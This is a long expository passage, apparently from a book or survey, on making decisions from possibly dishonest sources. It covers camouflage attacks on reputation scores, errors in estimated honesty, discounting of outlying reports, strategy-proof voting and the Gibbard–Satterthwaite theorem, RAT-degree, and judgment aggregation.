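The advantage of the draw in the eleven-source example depends on how many reviewers the attacker bribes. If, a third of the time, the attacker bribed four reviewers instead of seven, majority vote would always be right, while the draw would guarantee only about a 0.835 chance of being right. If the attacker bribed eight, the three honest reviewers could not get the correct answer onto the list, and both rules would guarantee only a 0.67 chance. A decision maker who is unsure how many reviewers the attacker can bribe may have good reason to keep majority vote.

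## An attacker who first earns trust

Every guarantee so far depends on Φ, the probabilities the decision maker assigns to the possible honest sets. In practice she has to estimate them mostly from her sources' past behavior, and a dishonest source can behave well for as long as she is scoring it.

### Scoring a source on its record

The simplest way to estimate a source's reliability is to count its true and false reports. If it has sent t true reports and f false ones, a common estimate of the chance that its next report is true is (t + 1)/(t + f + 2). A new account starts at 0.5, and eighteen true reports with no false ones raise the estimate to 0.95. Bai and colleagues list more elaborate methods. Some update a prior belief about each source. Others estimate the sources' reliability and the correct answers at the same time.

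These methods estimate how likely a source is to report the truth, but the guarantees need the probability that it is *honest*. Suppose a source is honest with probability p before it has reported anything, and let τ be the probability that an attacker would have told the truth in every report so far. If the record is clean, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{honest}\mid\text{clean record})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\tau}.$$

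If attackers lie at random half the time, then τ is about 1 in 260,000 after eighteen reports, and a source with a clean record is almost certainly honest. If attackers always tell the truth in their first twenty reports, τ is 1 and the probability that the source is honest is still p. Security researchers call this a camouflage attack. The attackers choose τ, so the decision maker can't rely on an estimate of it, just as they can't rely on an estimate of how likely a given report is.

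For example, suppose three strangers are each honest with probability 0.6, independently of one another, and any attackers among them are camouflaged. After eighteen true reports, each has a score of 0.95. Majority vote then appears to guarantee an accuracy of 0.993, but it guarantees only 0.648.

Because τ can't exceed 1, a clean record never lowers the probability that a source is honest. The decision maker can therefore ignore clean records, keep using p, and still have a valid guarantee, though perhaps a pessimistic one. False reports are more useful to her because, under the strong assumption of honesty, a single one proves that its source is dishonest if she later learns the truth.

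She can also test sources with questions whose answers she already knows. Wang and colleagues mention a crowdsourcing defence that does this, and another that disguises the test questions because attackers may learn to spot them. An attacker who can't spot the tests has to answer more questions truthfully, but disguising them doesn't catch one who saves a single lie for one important decision.

### How much harm does camouflage do?

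An attacker has to give the user true information while building trust. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, concluded that this generally isn't worthwhile for the attacker.

In their model, an advisor rates a series of targets, each equally likely to be good or bad. With probability p the advisor is honest and always reports what it observed. Otherwise it is an attacker, whose chance of telling the truth each time may depend on which of its earlier ratings were true. Camouflage is the special case where the attacker gives a fixed number of true ratings and then only lies.

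They measure harm by how much information the ratings carry about what the advisor observed. Before a rating, the user has one bit of uncertainty. If the rating is true with probability x, it removes

$$1+x\log_2 x+(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

bits. This is 1 if the rating is always true and 0 if it is true half the time. It is also 1 if the rating is always *false*, because a user who knows this can reverse it. The less information the ratings carry, the more harmful the attack.

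The results depend on what the user learns afterwards. A "blind" user never finds out which ratings were true, so an attacker gains nothing by building up a record. If p is at most one half, attackers can make the ratings useless by telling the truth often enough that each rating is true half the time. With p = 0.2, that means telling the truth with probability 0.375. If p is above one half, attackers do the most harm by always lying.

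An "aware" user learns after each rating whether it was true. To make n ratings worthless to her, attackers must make all 2ⁿ patterns of truths and lies equally likely. An advisor is honest with probability p, and an honest advisor never lies, so the pattern with no lies has probability at least p. The attack is possible only if p is at most 1/2ⁿ, which is 1/4 for two ratings and 1/32 for five. If p is higher, the most harmful attackers never produce the pattern with no lies and make all the others equally likely.

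With two ratings and p = 0.6, the information in bits is as follows:

| Attackers' behaviour | First rating | Second rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie both times | 0.029 | 1.000 | 1.029 |
| Tell the truth, then lie (camouflage) | 1.000 | 0.029 | 1.029 |
| Most harmful: at least one lie, each pattern equally likely | 0.163 | 0.232 | 0.395 |

Camouflage is no more harmful in total than lying both times, and the most harmful attack leaves the user with less than half as much information. In that attack, the attacker's first rating is honest only a third of the time. This fraction rises with more ratings but stays below one half.

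Most real users are somewhere in between, because they can judge past ratings but sometimes make mistakes. For two ratings, Wang and colleagues prove that any hindsight better than a coin toss gives the same limit of 1/4 as perfect hindsight. Their numerical results for five ratings show the same pattern. They also found that the most harmful attackers give a truthful first rating at most half the time, whichever kind of user they face.

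However, the measure counts every rating equally. In the table, camouflage leaves only 0.029 bits in the second rating, about an eighth of what the "most harmful" attack leaves there. If the first rating is of a calculator and the second of a banking app, an attacker who wants people to install the banking app should choose camouflage. The calculation also assumes that the user knows how attackers behave, since otherwise she couldn't reverse the lies of someone who always lies. A user who doesn't know when the attacker will start lying gets less information than the table shows.

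So a long probation protects the decision maker only if the true reports she gets during it are worth about as much as the decision the attacker is waiting for.

### When the honesty distribution is wrong

Suppose the decision maker believes Φ, but the true distribution is Φ′. We can measure how far apart they are by the total variation distance,

$$d=\tfrac12\sum_H\big|\Phi(H)-\Phi'(H)\big|.$$

Here d is the largest difference between the probabilities that Φ and Φ′ assign to the same collection of honest sets. A rule's guaranteed accuracy is the total probability of the collection it protects, so the true guarantee is at most d below the one she calculated.

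She may also have chosen the wrong rule. Her rule looks at least as good to her as the best one, and she misjudges each by at most d, so she ends up at most 2d below the best guarantee available.

For example, suppose she believes that three independent sources are honest with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but source 1 earned its 0.8 by camouflage and its true probability is 0.6. The distance d is then 0.2.

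| Rule | Guarantee she calculates | True guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Follow source 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Majority vote | 0.788 | 0.696 |
| Follow source 2 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

She follows source 1, and her guarantee falls by the full 0.2. Under majority vote it would have fallen by only 0.092, because source 1 can't decide the outcome alone. The best rule is to follow source 2, so she loses 0.100 by following source 1.

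For independent sources, d is at most the sum of the errors in the individual probabilities. With many sources, this bound is very loose. If she believes that eleven sources are each honest with probability 0.70 and the true probability is 0.65, the errors add up to 0.55, but the guarantee of majority vote falls only from about 0.92 to 0.85.

Φ can also be badly wrong even when every individual probability is right. In the earlier example, each of the two reviewers was honest with probability 0.7, whether they had unrelated owners or the same one. The distance between the distributions for these two cases is 0.42. A user who follows the first reviewer loses nothing by mistaking one distribution for the other, because her guarantee is 0.7 under both.

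When sources are independent, the true guarantee can be lower than the one she calculated only if she overestimates a source's honesty, which camouflage leads her to do.

### When errors cancel out

Bai and colleagues studied how errors in the estimates affect weighted majority voting. They distinguish a source's *trustworthiness*, its actual probability of reporting correctly, from the decision maker's *trust* in it, her estimate of that probability.

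Small errors in the estimated accuracies often make no difference, because the rule changes only when they reverse which of two opposing groups has more weight. If the sources have accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the decision maker follows source 1 as long as she estimates its accuracy to be above 7/9, or about 0.778. An estimate of 0.79 or 0.99 leads to the same decisions as the correct one, but an estimate of 0.77 makes her switch to majority vote, which lowers her accuracy from 0.800 to 0.788.

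In this example, a slight underestimate does harm, while an overestimate does none. Bai and colleagues, however, found that overestimates generally did more damage in their numerical example, and they advise erring on the low side.

Their two main theorems assume that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the sources she scores at 0.7, for example, have an average trustworthiness of 0.7. They also assume that each source's trustworthiness varies independently of the others'.

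The first theorem, *stability of correctness*, states that the decision maker's average accuracy is then exactly what she believes it to be. For example, if she follows a source with a score of 0.8 whose trustworthiness is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7, she is right 80% of the time on average. The same holds under any fixed weights because her accuracy changes linearly with any one source's trustworthiness, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out however widely the true values vary.

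She could still do better if she knew the true values, since she could then adjust the weights. The second theorem, *stability of optimality*, limits how much better. If ω is the accuracy she calculates from her estimates p̂, and each true value is within δ of the estimate, the gap is at most

$$\frac{1-\omega}{2}\sum_i\frac{\delta_i}{1-\hat p_i}.$$

Bai and colleagues also give a slightly tighter bound. In their running example, four sources with estimates of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6 give an accuracy of 0.845. With errors of up to 0.05, the tighter bound is 0.050. Even this bound is loose. Their proof shows that the gap is largest when every true value is at one end of its range, and averaging over the sixteen combinations of endpoints gives a gap of only about 0.006. In their experiments with identical sources, adding more sources barely changed the gap.

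Both theorems also apply to strategic sources if we replace the probability of reporting correctly with the probability of being honest. The guarantee for independent sources is the same sum of probabilities as the jurors' accuracy, so errors in the honesty probabilities affect it in the same way. The two assumptions are difficult to meet.

Camouflage biases scores upward. Bai and colleagues expect any remaining bias to be small if the decision maker has enough data, and they leave biased estimates to future work. But more data doesn't help when the attacker supplies it. Even a score that is accurate on average can be wrong in the cases that matter. If an account tells the truth in 95 out of 100 reports, 0.95 is an accurate summary of its record, even if the five lies are its only reports on malware.

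The errors may not be independent either. In the earlier example of fake-review sellers, a user who gives all three reviewers their average score of 0.76 has unbiased estimates, but she still overestimates the guarantee of majority vote because all three scores are too high on the same apps.

### Reports that disagree with the majority

A decision maker who doesn't trust her scores might instead treat any report that differs too much from the rest as dishonest and ignore it. *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems* (2019) describes two well-known systems of this type. The Beta Reputation System with filtering tries to identify and exclude unfair raters, while TRAVOS gives outlying ratings less weight.

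Muller, Liu and Zhang (2015), in *The Fallacy of Endogenous Discounting of Trust Recommendations*, argue that discounting a report because of its content is confirmation bias. An example is ignoring the one person who hated a film because nine others loved it. They do not object to discounting a report because its source is unreliable.

Their argument starts from Bayes' theorem. If the sources act independently, the probability that x is the truth, given reports r₁ to rₙ, is

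$$P(x\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)\;\propto\;P(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(r_i\mid x).$$

Each report contributes its own factor, which the decision maker can work out without looking at the other reports. The calculation therefore doesn't depend on how far a report deviates from the others.

Suppose an app is equally likely to be malware or safe, and three reviewers are each independently right with probability 0.7. Two call it malware and one calls it safe. The dissenting report cancels one of the others, so the probability of malware is 0.7. If the user throws out the dissenting report as an outlier, she gets 0.845, which is too high.

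Muller and colleagues accept that a deviant report is more likely to be a lie. The calculation already accounts for this. In their simulations, a target's quality falls into one of ten bands, and a recommender names the right band half the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. A recommendation for the eighth band multiplies the odds of that band by nine. If earlier evidence gave the eighth band a probability of only 0.001, the deviant report raises it to about 0.009, which barely changes the overall estimate.

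But if three more independent recommenders name the eighth band, its probability rises to about 0.87. A user who discards every recommendation for a band with a probability below 0.05, the cut-off in the simulations, would discard all four recommendations and the next hundred as well, so her probability for the band would stay at 0.001.

This can happen by chance. In the simulations, the first two recommenders agreed on the same wrong band with probability 1/36. When they did, the user tended to reject true recommendations and could accept more misleading ones. Her error then grew exponentially with the number of recommendations. The order of the evidence also mattered. A user who started with two recommendations for the lowest band rejected a later one for the eighth, but a user who started with a good experience of her own rejected the two low recommendations and accepted the high one.

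In a further simulation of 10,000 runs, users decided from the recommendations whether to deal with a target. Those who discounted deviant reports rejected at least one correct recommendation in 15–20% of cases and earned less than those who used every report. They still did much better than users who ignored recommendations, which may explain why discounting deviant reports caught on. Muller and colleagues therefore want designers to compare it with a proper calculation, not only with no filtering.

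If sources collude, their reports are no longer independent and the full proof fails. It still follows that the user shouldn't reject a report for conflicting with her own experience. For reports that conflict with each other, Muller and colleagues have only an informal argument. All members of a coalition can report the same thing, so a filter that favours common reports favours the coalition, and larger coalitions gain more.

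Suppose that, in the earlier case of eleven reviewers, the seven who were bribed agree on a lie. The four honest reviewers are then the outliers. A rule that picks at random among answers with at least four supporters is still right half the time, but it is always wrong if a filter removes the outliers first.

Muller and colleagues recommend clustering methods for finding coalitions. Bara's result rules out a general method that uses only the current reports, so clustering would also need other evidence, such as shared payment details or accounts created on the same day.

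## Voters who care about the outcome

In the previous sections, there was always a correct answer, and lying meant reporting a different one. In an election, there may be no correct answer, just outcomes that some voters like and others don't. A voter can still misreport by submitting a ranking that differs from her true preferences to get a result she prefers.

Suppose nine people choose among A, B and C by plurality. Each names one alternative, and the one with the most votes wins. Ties go to whichever comes first in the alphabet. The voters' true rankings are:

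| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins with four votes to B's three and C's two. The two C supporters like A least, so they are better off if they both vote for B, who then wins by five votes to four.

The two C supporters have to act together, because one switch only produces a four-all tie, which A wins. But if one of them had truly ranked B first, the sincere votes would be four for A, four for B and one for C, and the remaining C supporter could make B win by voting for B. A single voter can therefore gain by misreporting, so plurality is not strategy-proof.

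It is hard to say that this misreport does any harm. Five of the nine voters prefer B to A, and seven prefer B to C, so B would win a two-way vote against either. A user who is led by an attacker to install malware has made a mistake, whereas the C supporters' votes for B make some voters happier and others less happy.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no cleverer way of counting votes solves the problem. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

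- There are finitely many voters, and each may have any ranking of the alternatives.
- There are at least three alternatives, and each of them wins for some combination of rankings.
- The rule always picks a single winner and leaves nothing to chance.

Under these conditions, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite.

Dropping any of the conditions allows other strategy-proof rules. With two alternatives, majority vote is strategy-proof, as Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) note in *It's Not All Black and White*. A voter can misreport only by voting for the alternative she doesn't want. A rule that always picks the same alternative is also strategy-proof, since no ballot affects the outcome. Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice is strategy-proof too, because a voter's ballot counts only if it is drawn,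 and then she wants it to name her favourite.

Limiting the rankings that voters may have also helps. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, discusses voting by quotas, which a club might use to admit new members. Each voter lists the applicants she wants, and an applicant gets in with enough votes. This is strategy-proof if no voter's opinion of one applicant depends on who else gets in. It can fail if a voter wants Ann only in Bob's company. If she learns that Bob is sure to lose, she does better to leave Ann off her list as well. (The median rule, for alternatives that lie along a line, relies on a different limit of this kind.)

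### Why an honest majority protects sources but not voters

Majority vote cannot be manipulated when most of the sources are honest. In the nine-person election, however, two voters change the result even though the other seven vote sincerely.

The difference is that honest sources agree with one another. Seven honest reviewers out of nine would all vote for the correct answer, and two liars could not change the result. The seven sincere voters, by contrast, split four to three, so A leads by only one vote and two people can overturn it. Under plurality, a group that backs the runner-up has to be about as large as the winner's lead among everyone else to change the result. Honest sources all back the same answer, so its lead among them equals the number of honest sources.

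No group of voters can gain by misreporting when enough voters rank the same option first, either. If five of the nine rank A first, A wins whatever the other four do. Changing the result would require at least one of those five to misreport, and all five already have the winner they want.

The agreement among sources comes from the strong assumption of honesty. Wang and colleagues also distinguish their problem from voting by its purpose. A vote is meant to produce a result that the participants can accept, while the app user decides for herself and doesn't care whether the reviewers like her decision.

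### How the two criteria differ

Both criteria concern misreporting, but they differ in almost every detail:

| | Non-manipulable under an honest set | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who may misreport | Everyone outside the honest set | Any voter |
| What counts as a failure | A wrong answer | An outcome that the misreporting voter prefers |
| Preferences | Play no part | Needed to define a gain |
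| Size of the deviation | All dishonest sources jointly | One voter at a time |
| Which combinations count | Those in which the whole honest set gives the correct answer | Every combination of rankings |

A rule can meet either criterion without the other. The rule under which A always wins is strategy-proof but protects no honest set. Plurality protects every honest majority, but with three alternatives it isn't strategy-proof.

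"Honest" also means something different for a voter than for a source of information. Suppose a developer controls two of the three accounts that review his malware, and a user decides by majority vote whether to install it. The rule is strategy-proof because there are only two possible answers. The developer wants her to install the app, so he can do no better than report "safe" from both accounts, and she installs the malware. He is sincere as a voter, since he votes for the outcome he wants, but he is lying about the app. Strategy-proofness gives people a reason to reveal what they want, which is useful only to someone who needs to know that.

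Preferences also protect a voting rule by limiting which manipulations voters will attempt. For example, a voter who ranks C last will never help C to win. The model of dishonest sources can't rule out any attack this way, because an attacker may simply want the user to be wrong, and a broken sensor has no preferences.

### A stronger kind of monotone rule

Plurality is monotone in the sense introduced earlier, because extra support never hurts an answer, but strategy-proofness requires much more. In 1977 the economist Eitan Muller (not the Muller of Wang, Muller and Sun) and Satterthwaite proved that a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it satisfies a condition they called strong positive association. Under this condition, if A wins and some voters then change their rankings, A must still win as long as every voter still ranks A above every alternative they ranked below it before.

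Plurality violates this in the nine-person election. Suppose the two C supporters change their ranking from C, B, A to B, C, A. Candidate A is still last in their ranking, so no candidate has moved above it, but B now wins.

A strategy-proof rule must satisfy the condition because otherwise some voter could gain by misreporting. If a rule violates the condition, we can change the rankings one voter at a time until one voter's change makes B win instead of A. Every option she ranked below A is still below A in her new ranking. If she preferred B to A in her old ranking, she gains by submitting the new one. If she preferred A to B, then A is also above B in the new ranking, and a voter whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old one.

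Most Probable Realisation (MPR) can also violate this condition when there are three or more answers. If all sources are equally trustworthy, MPR is the same as plurality voting, and opponents of A can defeat it by switching their reports from C to B. MPR's guarantee still holds, because A wins whenever a protected honest set reports it.

Monjardet, Blin and Batteau (1981), in *Stability of Aggregation Procedures, Ultrafilters, and Simple Games*, characterised strategy-proofness by a condition that involves only two alternatives. If A wins and some rankings then change, B doesn't become the winner as long as everyone who preferred A to B still does. They claimed that this condition differed from strong positive association, but Eitan Muller (1982) showed in a comment under the same title that the two are equivalent.

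He proves by contradiction that strong positive association implies the other condition. Suppose B wins after the change. If we then move A and B to the top two places in everyone's ranking, keeping their order, no candidate has overtaken B, so B must still win. But no candidate has overtaken A either, compared with the rankings under which A won, so A must win too. A rule picks only one winner, so B cannot have won after the change.

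As a result, B can't win if every voter prefers A to B. This is because A wins for some combination of rankings, and everyone who preferred A to B in that combination still does.

### Decisive groups

A group of voters is decisive if an alternative wins whenever all the group's members rank it first, whatever everyone else does. When each person names one alternative, a decisive group is the same as a protected honest set, so any two decisive groups must share a voter. By the intersecting-family theorem, one rule can protect a whole collection of honest sets as long as every two of them share a member. Strategy-proofness is harder to achieve because it also restricts what a rule may do when voters split three ways.

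Take a strategy-proof rule that meets the conditions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Divide the voters into three groups in any way, and give them these rankings, with any other alternatives at the bottom:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Suppose A wins. Only group 1 prefers A to C, so the two-alternative condition implies that C can never win when everyone in group 1 prefers A to C, even if all the other voters want C.

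The same is true of B. Suppose group 1 ranks A, C, B and everyone else ranks C, B, A. C can't win, because group 1 prefers A to C. B can't win, because everyone prefers C to B. So A wins, although only group 1 prefers A to B. Similar steps cover every other pair of alternatives, so group 1 is decisive.

If B had won under the rankings in the table, the same reasoning would apply to group 2, the only one that prefers B to A. If C had won, it would apply to group 3, the only one that prefers C to B. So one of the three groups is decisive however we divide the voters.

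This implies that there is a dictator. We can split any decisive group of two or more voters into two parts and treat the voters outside it as a third group. One of the three must be decisive. The outsiders can't be, because they share no voter with the original group, so one of the two parts is. All the voters together are decisive, so we can start with them and keep splitting the decisive part until only one voter, the dictator, is left. *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) likewise proves the theorem by showing that every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one.

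Plurality has no dictator, so it must fail at some step of this argument. Suppose there are three voters, one with each ranking in the table. Each alternative gets one vote, and A wins the tie. Voter 2 ranks A last, so she gains by voting for C, which then wins with two votes.

With three sources, the decision maker could resolve a three-way split however she liked without lowering her guarantee. Among voters, the same freedom makes plurality manipulable, because however a rule resolves a three-way split, some voter may want to change the outcome.

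### Ultrafilters

The decisive groups of a strategy-proof rule form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) traces the idea to work by Cartan in 1937 and explains it as a way to make the notion of a "large" set precise:

- The set of everyone is large.
- A set is large exactly when its complement is not.
- If two sets are large, so is their overlap.

When the number of voters is odd, majorities have the first two properties of large sets but not the third. With three voters, for example, {1, 2} and {1, 3} are majorities, but their overlap, {1}, is not. Every maximal intersecting family has the first two properties, so only the third distinguishes the rules that are strategy-proof from the rules that protect honest sets.

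The three-way split shows why decisive groups have the third property. Suppose G and H are both decisive, and divide the voters into the overlap of G and H, the rest of G, and everyone outside G. The second part shares no voters with H, and the third shares none with G, so neither can be decisive. The overlap must therefore be decisive.

If there are finitely many voters, the overlap of all the decisive groups is also decisive. It can't contain two voters, because part of it would then be a smaller decisive group. It therefore contains a single voter, and the decisive groups are exactly the groups that contain this voter. For sources, this is the family for the rule "follow source 1".

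The earlier counts of maximal families show how much the third property excludes. With five participants and two answers, 81 rules protect one honest set in every complementary pair, and all 81 are strategy-proof because they are monotone. With three or more alternatives, only the five dictatorships remain strategy-proof, although each of the 81 families still has a rule that protects it. With seven participants, there are more than 1.4 million families and seven dictatorships.

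Ultrafilters also appear in Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking. Arrow required that the group adopt any unanimous preference, and that its ranking of two alternatives depend only on how individuals rank those two. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) proves that the decisive sets under such a rule form an ultrafilter, so with finitely many voters, Arrow's conditions also produce a dictator.

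With infinitely many voters, an ultrafilter need not contain a single decisive voter. Kirman and Sondermann (1972) examined this case in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* and, as the title suggests, thought that a kind of dictatorship survives.

Mihara (2000), in *Existence of a Coalitionally Strategyproof Social Choice Function*, constructs a voting rule of this kind. He numbers the voters 1, 2, 3 and so on, and lists the groups a planner could describe in words. The planner goes down the list and accepts a group as decisive if infinitely many voters belong both to it and to all the groups she has already accepted. For any rankings the rule allows, exactly one alternative's supporters form a decisive group, and that alternative wins. No coalition can gain by misreporting, because the supporters who made this alternative win include no one who prefers another.

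Mihara suggests interpreting an infinite electorate as finitely many people facing infinitely many possible states of the world. Each person's preferences depend on which state is the real one, and each person in each state counts as a voter. But if each person can tell only finitely many states apart, there is again a dictator, one person whose preference in one set of states that she can't distinguish settles the outcome.

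### How large a coalition has to be

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows only that, for some combination of rankings, some voter can gain by misreporting. Such combinations might be rare, particularly in a large election, where one vote seldom changes the result.

Suppose 10,000 sincere voters each choose between two front-runners as if by tossing a fair coin. The winner's lead is typically around 100 votes, the square root of 10,000. A coalition of ten additional voters who all back the trailing candidate changes the result about 8% of the time. A coalition of 100 does so about 68% of the time, and a coalition of 1,000 almost always does.

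Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein found the same threshold in 2007 for positional rules, which award points according to each voter's ranking. As the number of voters n grows, a coalition much smaller than √n can almost never change the outcome, while one much larger almost always can. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended the result in 2008 to a much broader class that includes most familiar voting rules. In 2013 Elchanan Mossel, Procaccia and Miklós Rácz showed that the chance of success for a coalition of size c√n rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c increases.

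These results assume that the sincere voters' rankings are independent draws and that no alternative is expected to win comfortably. If each of the 10,000 voters chose the favourite with probability 0.52, the expected lead would be 400 votes, and a coalition of 100 would succeed only about 0.1% of the time. Because the expected lead would grow in proportion to n, the coalition would have to grow in proportion to n rather than √n.

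The same arithmetic applies to sources. With 10,000 participants in all and two possible answers, it takes about 5,000 liars to defeat a majority vote if honest sources always agree. If honest sources are independently right 70% of the time, about 2,860 liars are enough, because 70% of the remaining 7,140 is about 5,000, or half of the total. If the sincere participants are voters who divide evenly, about a hundred liars have a good chance of deciding the result.

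The √n results take the size of the coalition as given and treat the sincere ballots as random, whereas the honesty distribution Φ describes uncertainty about who is sincere. Under the strong assumption of honesty, the correct answer determines every sincere report. Whether Φ is monotone therefore has no bearing on how evenly voters divide. A monotone Φ can also allow one source's honesty to depend on another's, but the √n results require voters to decide independently.

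### What voters believe about one another

Strategy-proofness has to hold even for a voter who knows exactly how everyone else will vote. In 2004, Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen replaced it with a requirement based on the voter's beliefs about the others' rankings. Given those beliefs, misreporting must not increase her chance of getting her first choice, or one of her top two, and so on down her ranking. Reporting honestly then maximises her expected utility, however strongly she feels about each alternative.

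Suppose a voter ranks C first, B second and A third, and believes that all rankings are equally likely for everyone else. She has no reason to vote for B instead of C, because B is no more likely than C to be one vote short of winning. Majumdar and Sen showed that a large class of rules passes the test under such uniform beliefs. But if a poll puts C well behind, a vote for B is more likely than a vote for C to change the outcome. They also proved that for almost all beliefs that treat the voters' rankings as independent, dictatorships are again the only rules that pass and respect unanimity.

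In 2015, however, Mohit Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen found non-dictatorial rules that pass the test when voters' beliefs are correlated, and that still pass it when those beliefs change slightly. Beliefs are correlated in this sense when each voter thinks that other voters' top few alternatives probably match her own. The C supporter then expects C to do well and has less reason to fear that she is wasting her vote.

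This kind of correlation and monotonicity of honesty both make agreement likely, but neither requires the other. Independent sources can have a monotone distribution, while two accounts with the same owner are perfectly correlated but don't have one. Correlation among voters' tastes works by changing what each voter expects to gain from a misreport, whereas Φ describes what the decision maker believes, and her guarantee doesn't depend on what the attackers expect.

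### How much a cautious voter needs to know

Misreporting can backfire, since a C supporter who votes for B may learn afterwards that C was one vote short. Hartman and colleagues therefore ask how many other ballots a voter must know before she can misreport without any risk. They call a misreport safe if, given what she knows, it never leaves her worse off than a sincere vote, however the remaining people vote. If it also leaves her better off in at least one case, it is a safe manipulation. A rule's RAT-degree is the smallest number of known ballots that can make a safe manipulation possible, where RAT stands for "risk-avoiding truthfulness".

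In the nine-person election, suppose one of the C supporters knows that four of the others voted for A and one for B. C can't win, because even if the three ballots she hasn't seen were all for C, it would have four votes with hers and lose the tie to A. She therefore risks nothing by voting for B, which wins if all three unseen ballots are for B. Two of those ballots come from B supporters and one from the other C supporter, so B wins if the other C supporter also switches.

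If she knows only the four votes for A, the four unseen ballots might all be for C. C would then win five to four if she votes sincerely but lose a tie with A if she switches, so a voter who won't take risks stays with C. With nine voters, five known ballots are the fewest that can make a misreport safe under plurality.

Hartman and colleagues show that under plurality, a voter generally needs to know about half the ballots to misreport safely. No other positional rule requires substantially more, and some require far fewer. Under anti-plurality, each voter votes against one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes against them wins. With 90 voters and nine candidates, a safe misreport can require knowing between 9 and 11 ballots, compared with 46 under plurality. This is because a voter can learn from a few ballots that a candidate has no chance, and can then safely vote against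 another candidate instead.

Yoshimura considers rules that use only first choices, treat all voters alike and choose any unanimous favourite. He also requires the winner to keep winning if another voter switches to it. The RAT-degree of any such rule is at most half the number of voters, rounded up. (For an even number of voters, this is one less than Hartman and colleagues' figure for plurality, because they count a tie as a separate outcome and Yoshimura's rules always pick one winner.)

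If the rule also elects any alternative that more than half the voters rank first, its RAT-degree equals this limit. If we think of voters as sources, such a rule protects every honest majority. So the rules that best resist liars when all sources are treated alike are also the ones where a cautious voter needs to know the most before lying.

Voting by quotas gives similar results when voters' opinions of applicants do depend on who else gets in. If an applicant needs q votes out of n, the RAT-degree, which is the number of known ballots that can make a misreport safe, is the smaller of q and n − q + 1. In a club of nine that requires five votes for every applicant, the degree is five. It is three if the club requires seven votes, because three known refusals are enough to reject an applicant, and one if it requires all nine.

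A rule can offer few opportunities for manipulation and still let voters use them without risk. Yoshimura's example is a rule that adopts an alternative if everyone votes for it and otherwise keeps the status quo. When voters outnumber alternatives and none is indifferent between two of them, this rule has the fewest manipulable combinations of rankings among comparable rules. But a voter who sees one ballot for a different alternative knows that her favourite can't win. If she prefers the alternative on that ballot to the status quo, she can safely vote for it.

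None of these results assumes a probability distribution. The voter considers every way the unseen ballots could turn out, just as the decision maker considers every possible attack, but here the person misreporting worries about the worst case. This makes the rule look safer than it would against the attackers in Wang and colleagues' model, who know both the rule and the honest sources' reports. An attacker who only wants the user to get the answer wrong also has little to lose if a lie fails.

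A rule can therefore have a high RAT-degree and still give a very poor guarantee. In another of Yoshimura's examples, the alternatives are numbered 0, 1 and 2. If the votes are not unanimous, the rule adds up the numbers and takes the remainder after division by 3. With nine voters, a cautious person has to know all eight other ballots before she can safely misreport, because any ballot she hasn't seen could make the result whatever she votes for. But if eight honest voters report 0 and one liar reports 1, the rule picks 1.

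## Committees that judge a question of fact

Three professors must decide whether a colleague deserves tenure. Under the university's rules, he deserves it if and only if he is good at both teaching and research. The professors disagree about both:

| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Deserves tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
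| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority votes are inconsistent. Most judges find the candidate good at teaching and most find him good at research, yet most vote to reject him. Philosophers call this the discursive paradox.

A committee like this resembles both the app reviewers and the voters, because there is a fact to find but the judges may also care about the outcome. Dietrich and List use this example in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007) to ask when a judge can gain by misreporting.

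The committee could avoid the inconsistency in two ways. Under premise-based voting, it votes on teaching and research and works out the verdict from the results, so the candidate gets tenure. Under conclusion-based voting, it votes only on tenure and denies it, without making a finding about his teaching or research.

Some theorists of democracy prefer premise-based voting because they want a group to decide for reasons it has agreed on. Premise-based voting can also be more accurate. Suppose each judge is independently right about each premise 70% of the time, and the four combinations of good and bad teaching and research are equally likely. Eleven judges then reach the right verdict about 92% of the time if they vote on the premises, and 86% if they vote on the conclusion. With three judges, both rules are right about 81% of the time.

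### Voting against a premise one believes

Under premise-based voting, judge 3 can block tenure that she thinks is undeserved. She believes that the candidate is good at research, but if she votes "no" on research, that premise fails by two votes to one and the committee denies tenure. Judge 2 could do the same by voting "no" on teaching. Under conclusion-based voting, neither judge can gain by voting dishonestly, because a judge who opposes tenure can do no better than vote against it.

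Whether judge 3 uses the opportunity depends on what she wants. Dietrich and List therefore give two definitions, one about opportunities and one about incentives.

The first doesn't mention preferences. A judge can manipulate a rule if she disagrees with the committee about some proposition, but could make the committee agree with her about it by submitting different judgments. A rule is non-manipulable if no judge can ever do this on any proposition. In symbols, let A_i be the set of propositions that judge i accepts, and let F be the rule. For every proposition p and every alternative submission A_i*,

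$$\begin{aligned}&\text{if } A_i \text{ disagrees with } F(A_1,\dots,A_i,\dots,A_n) \text{ on } p,\\ &\text{then } A_i \text{ disagrees with } F(A_1,\dots,A_i^*,\dots,A_n) \text{ on } p.\end{aligned}$$

The second definition is strategy-proofness, as for voters, except that each judge's preferences are over the sets of propositions that the committee might accept.

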